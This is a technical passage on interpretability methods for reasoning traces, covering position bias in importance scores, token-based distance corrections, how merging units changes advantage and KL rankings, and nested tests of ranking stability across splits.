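Dilution alone can give an early sentence about twice the score of a late one. Suppose every sentence in a 120-sentence trace divides its attention equally among all earlier sentences. Sentence 20 then receives an average of 0.018 from each later sentence, and sentence 100 receives 0.009. Bogdan and colleagues skip the four nearest sentences, but this barely changes the ratio because it corrects for proximity, not dilution. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully correct for proximity either.

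They see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. They report that exploratory checks found no evidence that position invalidates any of their findings, and they chose the four-sentence rule over a fuller correction such as reweighting attention by position. The appendix gives no figures from these checks, so readers can't judge how large a bias the checks would have detected. The paper still lists confounding by position as a limitation of the receiver-head analyses.

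Self-checking sentences, for example, are among the types that receive the most attention from receiver heads, and they tend to come in the second half of a trace. Their high scores understate their importance if dilution is the stronger effect, but are partly due to being close to the end if proximity is stronger.

Position could either raise or lower the correlation of 0.22 between receiver-head scores and influence measured by rollouts. Both measures average over the same later sentences, so they may share a trend along the trace that raises the correlation. Recomputing the correlation after removing the trend from both measures would show which effect position has.

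### Gradients and the first correct answer

Gradient methods can also have position biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares the scores that methods give each token position with the scores expected without bias. Integrated gradients seem more balanced across positions than plain gradients, although they favour some tokens over others, such as full stops over commas. The paper argues that such biases can depend on the method, the model and even the random seed, so analysts should measure them on the model they are studying.

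In long reasoning traces, the signs of the gradient values also vary with position. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* found that the values in the first segments often add up to a negative number. Ranking by signed sums would put these segments near the bottom, even though they set up the problem. This is one reason the paper's strength score uses absolute values.

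The paper also locates each trace's decision segment, the first one that derives the correct answer. It finds that 40% of important segments come after the decision segment, and concludes that checking the answer or exploring further can still be crucial. It also finds that 57% of unimportant segments come before the decision segment, often because the model repeats itself or abandons an attempt.

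About 60% of important segments and 57% of unimportant ones come before the first correct answer, so position relative to that answer hardly separates the two groups. If a third of all segments are important, as under the paper's final settings, roughly 34% of the segments before the decision segment are important, compared with 31% of those after it.

Position matters more for the two kinds of unimportant segment. Of the segments the paper rejects for low strength, 64% come before the decision segment. The paper also rejects segments for high consistency, meaning that nearly all their tokens push the answer in the same direction. This rule mostly removes late text, since 72% of the segments it rejects come after the decision segment.

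Rollouts would probably give many of the late important segments low scores, because the answer has often settled by then. Gradients instead measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the finished text. If a late segment repeats the answer, the model can copy it from there, so the segment may score highly even though the model would have given the same answer without it. A high gradient score after the first correct answer is therefore weak evidence that checking changed the outcome.

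The training results modestly support keeping some late segments. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training only on the text up to the first correct answer gave 46.2% accuracy with greedy decoding and 51.0% with sampling, both 0.7 points lower than training on the selected segments. Both versions included the first and last segments whatever their scores, so the experiment doesn't test how well gradients score the two ends of a trace.

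### Separating position from function

Some kinds of sentence occur almost entirely at one end of a trace. In Bogdan and colleagues' data, sentences that set up the problem have an average position of about 0.1, where 0 is the start of the trace and 1 is the end, and moderate to high counterfactual importance. Sentences that state the final answer have an average position of about 0.9 and the lowest counterfactual importance of any type. The sentences' functions could explain this difference, but so could a general decline in importance along the trace.

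Bogdan and colleagues plot the average importance of each type against its average position. The plot reveals the overlap between position and function but doesn't separate their effects. To do that, an analyst has to compare different types of sentence at similar positions. An invented example shows how much this can change:

| | Early half | Late half | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 80 sentences, average 0.10 | 20 sentences, average 0.02 | 0.084 |
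| Computation | 20 sentences, average 0.12 | 80 sentences, average 0.03 | 0.048 |

Computation scores higher in both halves, but planning scores higher overall because most of it comes early. The published results don't show that planning sentences get their advantage this way. Comparing the sentence types within five or ten position bins would be an easy check, because it needs no new rollouts.

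The check would work better for common sentence types than for rare ones. Final-answer sentences make up only 0.7% of the total, or about 20 sentences across 20 traces, and nearly all of them come late in the trace. With almost no early ones to compare, no statistical method can separate the effect of their function from that of their position.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as the same position. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) introduced an error 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through a correct solution, cut off the rest and let the model continue. At the 25% point, an eight-step solution has six steps left and a 20-step solution has 15. Grouping solutions by the fraction completed therefore combines solutions with very different numbers of steps left in which to recover.

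Binning by the number of steps left can introduce another bias. In Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. If solutions to the two sets differ in length, the mix of easy and hard problems will vary between bins. The analyst then needs to compare solutions within each dataset as well as within each bin.

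### Measuring distance in tokens

Larger units change any correction that counts distance in units. Bogdan and colleagues' rule of skipping the four nearest sentences leaves out about 116 tokens at 29 tokens per sentence. Applied to other units in a trace of 4,208 tokens, the same rule skips much more:

| Unit | Tokens skipped | Share of the trace | Share of units with no score |
|---|---|---|---|
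| Sentence (29 tokens) | 116 | 3% | 3% |
| Paragraph of five sentences (145 tokens) | 580 | 14% | 17% |
| Semantic chunk of 300 tokens | 1,200 | 29% | 36% |

The last column counts the final five units, which have no later units left after the rule skips four. With 300-token chunks, these units make up more than a third of the trace. The rule also discards most medium-range attention, which may include attention from a calculation to the plan just before it. A paragraph could therefore rank lower than its own sentences only because the rule ignored more of the text that used it.

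Exponential weighting has the same problem. When $r$ is 0.79, the weight halves about every three units, which is roughly 90 tokens for average sentences and 900 for 300-token chunks. Wei and colleagues' cap of 100 units complicates this because, in long traces, it merges paragraphs of reasoning but rarely those of the final answer. The final answer determines $r$, so the decay rate is based on ordinary paragraphs but applied to merged units that may be several times longer.

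Counting in tokens avoids this. An analyst who uses attention can skip the same number of tokens after every source unit, for example 116, whatever the splitter. If the limit falls inside a later unit, only the tokens beyond it count. For deletion scores, the weights can apply to individual tokens:

$$W_h(u_i)=\frac{\sum_{j>e_i}w_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}}{\sum_{j>e_i}w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=2^{-(j-e_i)/h}$$

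Here $e_i$ is the position of the last token in $u_i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the fall in the log probability of token $j$ when the analyst deletes $u_i$. The weight halves every $h$ tokens. The weighting needs no extra forward passes, because AttriCoT already computes the log probability of each token before averaging over units. Keeping $h$ the same for every split ensures that sentence and paragraph scores cover the same range of later text. Reporting results for a short and a long $h$, such as 100 and 1,000 tokens, shows whether a unit's influence is mostly local.

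Position along the trace is worth measuring in tokens too. If the first 50 units have 20 tokens each and the last 50 have 60 each, the unit halfway down the list is only a quarter of the way through the text. Token position is an imperfect measure, since a long formula adds many tokens but little reasoning, but it stays the same when the analyst changes the splitter.

### Choosing a correction

Token distance makes scores from different splits easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the effects of dilution or a settled answer. To account for those effects, the analyst needs to compare units in similar circumstances.

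For rollout scores, it is probably best to group units by the entropy of the answer distribution just before each one. This compares units that had the same uncertainty left to resolve, whether the model settled on an answer early or late. Dividing each score by the remaining entropy becomes unreliable near the end of the trace, when little entropy remains. At 98% agreement among rollouts, a score of 0.01 that arises by chance is a tenth of the remaining entropy.

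For attention, a position-matched baseline is easy to compute. It is the score a unit would get if every later token spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Dividing the unit's actual score by this baseline corrects for dilution. To correct for proximity as well, the analyst can estimate from many traces how attention falls with distance and use that curve instead of an even spread.

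The random stretches from the previous section can also provide a position-matched baseline if the analyst draws them from the same part of the trace. This corrects for both length and position and works with any score, but it leaves less text to draw from. A third of a 4,208-token trace holds only 11 separate stretches of 120 tokens. Other traces can supply more stretches, though the model may settle on an answer earlier or later in them.

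Bins work better for comparing types of unit than for ranking the units of one trace. Each bin needs enough units of each type. A wide bin leaves some of the position effect in place, and narrowing it removes more of the effect but makes each average noisier.

Whether to correct for position depends on what the analyst wants to know. The late rise in AttriCoT's plain average comes from the denominator, so it needs correcting in any comparison across positions. A sentence written after the answer has settled gets a low rollout score, which is accurate because the sentence changed little. The uncorrected rollout score is therefore the right one for finding what determined the answer in one trace. An analyst who wants to learn whether planning matters more than computation in general has to correct for position, because otherwise the result may only show that models plan before they calculate.

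## Testing whether a ranking survives a change of unit

The corrections for length and position do not change the units. To test whether a ranking depends on the units, an analyst has to split the same traces differently, score them again and compare the rankings. Some disagreement is inevitable, because merging two units can change the ranking even if every score is exact.

### How merging reverses a ranking

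The advantage, the signed score used in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, shows this most clearly. Let $V_i$ be the probability that a rollout started just after unit $u_i$ succeeds, and $V_0$ the probability before the first unit. The advantage of a unit is the change in this probability across it:

$$A(u_i)=V_i-V_{i-1}$$

A rollout can be counted as a success if it reaches the correct answer or if it reaches the same answer as the original trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses the second definition for most of its analyses and calls the result self-advantage. The two definitions differ when the original answer is wrong. A sentence that commits the model to its mistake then has a positive self-advantage, but it lowers the chance of a correct answer if that chance was above zero. An analyst who compares splits has to use the same definition for all of them.

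The probability of success after one unit is also the probability before the next, so the advantages of neighbouring units add up, as the signed changes in the answer distribution did earlier. The sum $A(u_1)+A(u_2)$ is $V_2-V_0$, which is the advantage of the two units merged into one. The advantages in a trace therefore have the same total however the analyst splits it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of success starts at 0.30 and goes to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95 over three sentences.

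| Split | Advantages | Highest-ranked unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 / 3 | −0.20, +0.50, +0.35 | Sentence 2 |
| 1–2 / 3 | +0.30, +0.35 | Sentence 3 |
| 1 / 2–3 | −0.20, +0.85 | Sentences 2–3 |

Sentence 2 has the largest advantage, but 0.20 of its 0.50 only makes up for the damage done by sentence 1. If the two form one paragraph, that paragraph scores +0.30 and ranks below sentence 3. All the scores are correct, but the paragraph score measures the net gain from the mistake and the recovery, so it doesn't show where the model recovered, as the sentence scores do.

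Merging can also move units up the ranking. If success rises from 0.30 to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 over three sentences, their advantages are +0.20, +0.20 and +0.25, and the third ranks first. Merging the first two adds their advantages to give +0.40, which puts the merged unit first. With exact advantages, a merger can move a unit below another only if the unit it merges with has a negative advantage, and above another only if that advantage is positive.

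Gradual changes are common in real traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that when Qwen3-1.7B answered incorrectly in thinking mode, its probability of reaching that wrong answer climbed gradually in 59% of responses and suddenly in 24%. For three models of different sizes without thinking mode, the climb was gradual in 39% to 46% of incorrect responses and sudden in 48% to 56%.

These categories depend on the unit. The paper calls a climb sudden if a single step covers at least half of it, and it splits the maths solutions into steps at blank lines. Four steps of +0.20 therefore make a gradual climb, but merging them in pairs gives two steps of +0.40, and the same climb becomes sudden. Responses in thinking mode had hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand, while the others had dozens to just over a hundred. Part of the difference between the two modes may therefore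 come from the finer division of the longer responses. Merging steps in the thinking-mode responses until both kinds of response have a similar number would test this.

### Scores that don't add up

Most importance scores aren't additive. The table compares three scores for the original example, treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the only two answers.

| Score | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | 1–2 merged | 2–3 merged |
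|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −0.20 | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.30 | +0.85 |
| Absolute advantage | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Resampling importance (KL) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 2.38 |

Taking absolute values before adding stops opposite changes from cancelling. The absolute advantages of sentences 1 and 2 add up to 0.70, but the merged unit's is only 0.30. A merged unit's absolute advantage can never exceed the sum of its parts' absolute advantages, and it is smaller whenever the parts have opposite signs.

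Changing the unit can change how many units count as important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls a step consequential if its absolute advantage is above 0.1. Three sentences that each add 0.05 would not qualify, but a paragraph made up of all three would. If one sentence adds 0.20 and the next removes 0.20, both would qualify, but a paragraph made up of the two would score zero. So the share of consequential sentences isn't comparable with the share of consequential paragraphs.

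The KL divergence for two sentences together can be smaller or larger than the sum of their separate scores. Sentences 1 and 2 total 0.70 when measured separately but score 0.18 together, because they move the distribution in opposite directions. Sentences 2 and 3 move it in the same direction, yet they total 1.11 separately and score 2.38 together. The combined score is larger because the divergence depends on ratios. Across sentences 2 and 3, the share of wrong answers falls from 90% to 5%, an 18-fold drop, and the formula weights the logarithm of that ratio by the initial 90%. The chain rule from the section on length applies to averages over the traces a model might write, so it doesn't make the scores add up within one trace.

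The divergence also ranks sentence 3 slightly above sentence 2 before any merging, so an analyst who changes the score and the splitter at the same time can't tell which change altered the ranking.

Meaning-filtered scores fail to add up for another reason, which is that each unit has its own comparison group. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model would write $u_i$ at that point, and $W_i$ the probability of success after the other units it might have written. The probability of success before the unit is a mixture of the two cases, like the answer distributions in the section on sentences, so the advantage over the alternatives is:

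$$V_i-W_i=\frac{A(u_i)}{1-\pi_i}$$

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* proves this result but doesn't apply it to data, because it is difficult to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same. Under this filter, a merged unit's score can differ from the sum of its sentences' scores. Suppose the model would write sentence 1 half the time and then sentence 2 a tenth of the time. The filtered scores are −0.20/0.5 = −0.40 and 0.50/0.9 = +0.56, which add up to +0.16. The model would write both sentences only 5% of the time, so the merged score is 0.30/0.95 = +0.32, twice the sum.

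Rescaling can break additivity even when the raw scores are additive. The credit in Ielanskyi and colleagues' RREDCoT method is a difference between successive values, like the advantage, but they normalize the scores within each trace. One of their normalizations divides each score by the sum of the scores' absolute values. In the example, that sum is 1.05 for three sentences and 0.65 when the first two form one unit. Sentences 1 and 2 then get −0.19 and +0.48, which add up to +0.29, while the merged unit gets +0.46. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order within one split, but the constant can differ between splits, so analysts should compare splits using the raw scores.

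### The nested comparison

A test of whether a ranking depends on the unit has six steps:

1. Nest the splits, so that every boundary in the coarse split is also a boundary in the fine one.
2. Score both levels with the same method, using separate rollouts or measurements for each.
3. Convert both sets of scores to one common unit.
4. Compute a rank correlation and the overlap between the top-ranked units.
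5. Run the same split twice and compute the same two figures, to see how much disagreement comes from noise.
6. Shift the coarse boundaries and repeat the comparison.

Sentences nest inside paragraphs if the sentence splitter also cuts at every blank line. They also nest inside semantic chunks if the chunking model only picks the numbers of the sentences where chunks begin, as suggested earlier. If the two splits don't nest, a difference in the ranking could come from the size of the units or from boundaries in different places.

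Separate rollouts matter because sharing them makes the sentence and paragraph rankings agree more than two independent measurements would. If both levels use the same rollouts, a paragraph's measured advantage is the sum of its sentences' measured advantages, including their sampling errors.

Separate rollouts don't have to take extra compute. An analyst who already has 100 rollouts at each sentence boundary can split them at random into halves of 50, then use the first half to score sentences and the second to score paragraphs. The second half contains all the rollouts needed for paragraphs because every paragraph boundary is also a sentence boundary. Scoring the sentences again with the second half gives the repeated run for step 5. The scores will be noisier than with all 100 rollouts.

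This shortcut works for the advantage and for resampling importance. Counterfactual importance also requires finding and filtering the replacement paragraphs, and deletion scores require a new forward pass for each paragraph.

### Choosing the common unit

When the score is the advantage, the sentence scores in a paragraph add up to the paragraph's own score, except for noise, so comparing the sums with the paragraph scores only checks the software. A more useful test is whether the top-ranked paragraphs contain the top-ranked sentences. The analyst can give each paragraph the score of its highest-scoring sentence and compare the resulting ranking with the ranking by paragraph score.

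The following invented trace has four paragraphs of three sentences each, and success starts at 0.30.

| Paragraph | Sentence advantages | Paragraph advantage | Highest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20, +0.50, 0 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0, −0.15, 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, +0.35, 0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

Kendall's tau is a rank correlation equal to the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This suggests good agreement even though the rankings put different paragraphs first. The two top-ranked sets don't overlap if each contains one paragraph, but they overlap completely if each contains two.

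A rank correlation also gives a lot of weight to units that hardly matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, about 2% of steps were consequential in Qwen3-1.7B's non-thinking responses and about 0.5% in its thinking responses. At 2%, a trace of 144 units would have about three consequential ones. The other 141 would dominate the correlation, and their order would be mostly noise.

The size of the top-ranked set matters for the same reason. In a trace with three consequential units, the top 20% would contain 29 units, most of them there by chance. A size close to the number of units that reappear in a repeated run makes more sense. The analyst should also report the overlap expected by chance. If each ranking puts four of 20 paragraphs in its top set, two unrelated rankings share 0.8 paragraphs on average.

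Some traces have no meaningful ranking to compare across units. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a model that can evaluate a logical expression correctly from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have succeeded anyway. Every sentence and paragraph in such a trace has zero advantage, so any order among them comes from chance.

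A hint in the prompt can have much the same effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 people's accounts of their own behaviour, with and without a sentence stating an expert's opinion. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the opinion and 15% with it. In a comparison of splits, responses with no consequential steps would lower the average correlation for reasons unrelated to the choice of unit. The analyst should report how many there are and analyse the rest separately. The rest should include every response that has a consequential unit under either split, because selecting by one split alone would favour that split.

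### How much two identical runs disagree

An analyst needs a repeated run to tell whether a disagreement between two ways of splitting a response comes from the units or from sampling noise. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* is a good model for this check, although it splits each response in only one way. It divides the 50 rollouts at each boundary into two halves of 25, selects important steps from one half and checks them against the other.

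They did this with two ways of selecting steps. The simpler one tests each step separately for a difference between the rollouts before and after it. Only 10% to 36% of the steps it selected passed the same test in the second half. The signs of their differences agreed between the halves in 51% to 69% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An analyst who selected sentences this way would lose most of them in a second run, even with the same splitter.

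The second method looks for change points and, like *Forking Fast*, pools the rollouts between them, assuming that the probability of success is constant there. It keeps a jump only if the jump is very probably larger than 0.1 and clearly belongs to a single step. Between 97% and 99% of the steps selected this way passed again in the second half.

When success is near 50%, comparing two boundaries with 50 rollouts each reliably detects only changes of about 0.28. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per boundary. Pooling helps because a level stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts.

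This advantage shrinks when the analyst uses larger units. In the paper's simulations, the first stage of the method found a jump of 0.1 in 96% of cases with 25 boundaries on each side, but in only 54% with ten. An analyst who merges the 25 sentences on each side of a jump into ten paragraphs and keeps 50 rollouts per boundary is therefore much less likely to find the same jump. Using 125 rollouts per paragraph boundary would keep the total number of rollouts the same and make the comparison fairer.

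Change points also depend on the unit in a way that more rollouts can't fix. The method requires each level stretch to cover at least two boundaries. In the simulations, it marked both ends of a temporary change in about 99% of cases when the change lasted three to five steps, but it never marked a change that lasted one step. If a mistake lowers the probability of success for four sentences before the model corrects it, a sentence split would probably show two consequential units, the mistake and the correction. A paragraph split would show neither if only one paragraph boundary falls inside those four sentences.

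Gradual changes are a problem for small units. When the simulated probability rose steadily over five steps, the method marked a single step as consequential in 81% of cases, although no step mattered more than the others. If those steps were sentences in one paragraph, splitting by paragraph would assign the whole rise to that paragraph, which describes the change better.

The repeated runs also show how much rankings can differ when the unit stays the same. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* ranked steps by the raw differences from one half of the rollouts and tested how well that ranking identified the consequential steps in the other half. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ranking scored about 0.6, and about 0.3 for thinking responses. A similar score between a sentence split and a paragraph split would therefore not be evidence that the unit matters.

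For correlations, a standard formula gives the approximate upper limit. If two runs on sentences have a correlation of $r_s$ after conversion to paragraphs, and two runs on paragraphs have a correlation of $r_p$, then noise alone limits the correlation between the levels to about

$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{r_s\,r_p}$$

With invented values of 0.60 and 0.70, the limit is about 0.65. A correlation of 0.63 between the two levels would then mean that changing the unit made little difference to the ranking, while 0.30 would mean it changed the ranking a lot. The formula assumes independent errors and is only approximate for ranks. Units in the same trace also affect one another, so the analyst should compute the uncertainty by resampling whole traces rather than individual units.

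### Shifting the boundaries

A difference between the sentence and paragraph rankings may come from where the paragraphs happen to start. To check this, the analyst shifts the paragraph boundaries by one sentence at a time and ranks the units again. Recomputing the advantage takes no new rollouts, because every shifted boundary is still a sentence boundary, where rollouts already exist.

The twelve-sentence trace above has three possible alignments for groups of three sentences, with shorter groups at the ends:

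| Groups | Advantages | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 | +0.30, +0.15, −0.15, +0.35 | 10–12 |
| 1, 2–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 | −0.20, +0.55, +0.10, −0.15, +0.35 | 2–4 |
| 1–2, 3–5, 6–8, 9–11, 12 | +0.30, +0.10, −0.10, +0.35, 0 | 9–11 |

The group containing sentence 11 and the group containing sentence 2 take the top two places in all three rankings, and the group containing sentence 11 is first in two of them. So an analyst can safely report that these two passages matter most, but their order depends on whether sentence 1 is grouped with sentence 2.

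Natural paragraphs and semantic chunks vary in length, so moving all their boundaries together is less useful. The analyst can instead move one boundary at a time by a sentence in each direction and count how often each sentence belongs to a top-ranked unit. A sentence that stays in the top set after nearly every shift is a safer finding than one that leaves it when a single boundary moves. The analyst can leave out shifts that separate an equation from its introduction, because the broken text may also change the deletion scores.

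### Published experiments that change the splitter

No published study appears to score the same reasoning traces at several granularities and compare the importance rankings. The closest experiments change the unit but measure something else.

| Units compared | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or segments, both chosen by gradient scores | Accuracy after training | 46.1% or 46.9% (greedy); 50.8% or 51.4% (sampled) |
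| An average of 22.5 or 33.5 segments per trace | Accuracy after training | 46.9% or 51.5% (greedy); 51.7% or 51.5% (sampled) |
| Blank lines, attention shifts or blocks of 256 tokens | Accuracy after memory compression | 60.0%, 60.0% or 56.7% |
| Paragraphs or sentences | How often each kind of reasoning occurs | Main patterns broadly consistent |

The first two experiments come from *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*. To compare tokens with segments, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on either the 45% of tokens with the largest absolute gradient values or a similar amount of text from the strongest segments. The model trained on segments scored 0.8 points higher with greedy decoding and 0.6 points higher with sampling. The researchers conclude that segments preserve the coherence of the reasoning better than single tokens.

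The evidence for this is weak, since one more solved AIME problem would add almost 0.6 points to the greedy average. Even a larger gap would not show that segments identify importance better, because a model may learn more from connected text than from scattered tokens, whatever their importance. Both selections came from the same gradient values, so the researchers could have compared the rankings directly by counting how many of the top tokens were inside the selected segments. The paper reports only accuracy and output length.

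The second experiment switches to a broader list of transition words, as described in the section on length. Besides the change in accuracy, the trained model's average output fell from 13,506 to 12,646 tokens with greedy decoding and from 9,388 to 9,167 with sampling. The paper suggests that these traces contained few filler words because stronger models had written them, so the extra boundaries isolated the important reasoning more precisely. But a new split can change how much text the method selects, and the paper doesn't report the share of tokens selected under the new list. The difference may therefore come partly from the amount of training text.

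Liu and colleagues ran the third experiment, on 30 competition problems. The splitter affects their method mainly by determining how much memory each segment gets. When they added this allocation to their baseline without the method's other main component, accuracy didn't change on the 30 problems but rose by 1.8 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The smaller set was therefore poorly suited to detecting differences between splitters, and the tie between blank lines and attention shifts is little evidence about either. They also calculate an importance value for every segment, which varied more than elevenfold in one example, but they don't compare these values across splitters.

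In the fourth experiment, Chen and colleagues re-split 100 traces. Their main findings, about how often correct and incorrect traces contain particular kinds of reasoning, stayed broadly the same. That is useful evidence for the labels but not for importance rankings, because two splits can contain similar proportions of planning and still produce rankings that identify different plans as the one that changed the answer.

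Chen and colleagues' labels also show how merging can hide a difference. They combined their 17 categories into five groups and repeated the analysis. The group containing hypotheses and analogies did not differ significantly between successful and unsuccessful traces, although the two categories had shown distinct patterns when analysed separately. They merged categories rather than units of text, but averaging over a larger group can hide an effect in both cases.

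Two other studies come close to this test, but neither compares units on the same task. Ielanskyi and colleagues changed the scoring method and kept the split fixed, whereas a test of granularity would change the split and keep the scoring method fixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses paragraphs for its maths problems and sentences for its moral judgements. Because the tasks differ too, its results don't isolate the effect of changing the unit.

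### Explanations at several levels

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes et al., 2025) describes a related method, which attributes generated text, such as a summary or an answer, to parts of the model's input. The method first scores large units such as sentences, then splits the most important ones into smaller units such as phrases or words and scores those. This takes far fewer model calls than scoring every word of a long document.

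The method is a sensible way to save compute on reasoning traces too, but it doesn't test whether the ranking survives a change of unit. The coarse scores determine which units the analyst examines more closely, so most of the text never gets a fine score to compare. In the three-sentence example, sentences 1 and 2 score +0.30 as one unit, and sentence 3 scores +0.35. An analyst who examines only the top-ranked unit never discovers that sentence 2 has an advantage of +0.50.

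To estimate how often a coarse ranking misses important sentences, the analyst can divide a random sample of the lower-ranked paragraphs, as well as the top-ranked ones, and score their sentences. If none of 50 sampled lower-ranked paragraphs contains a sentence that would have made the top set, probably fewer than 6% of all lower-ranked paragraphs do. If several of the 50 do, the analyst needs sentence scores for the whole trace.
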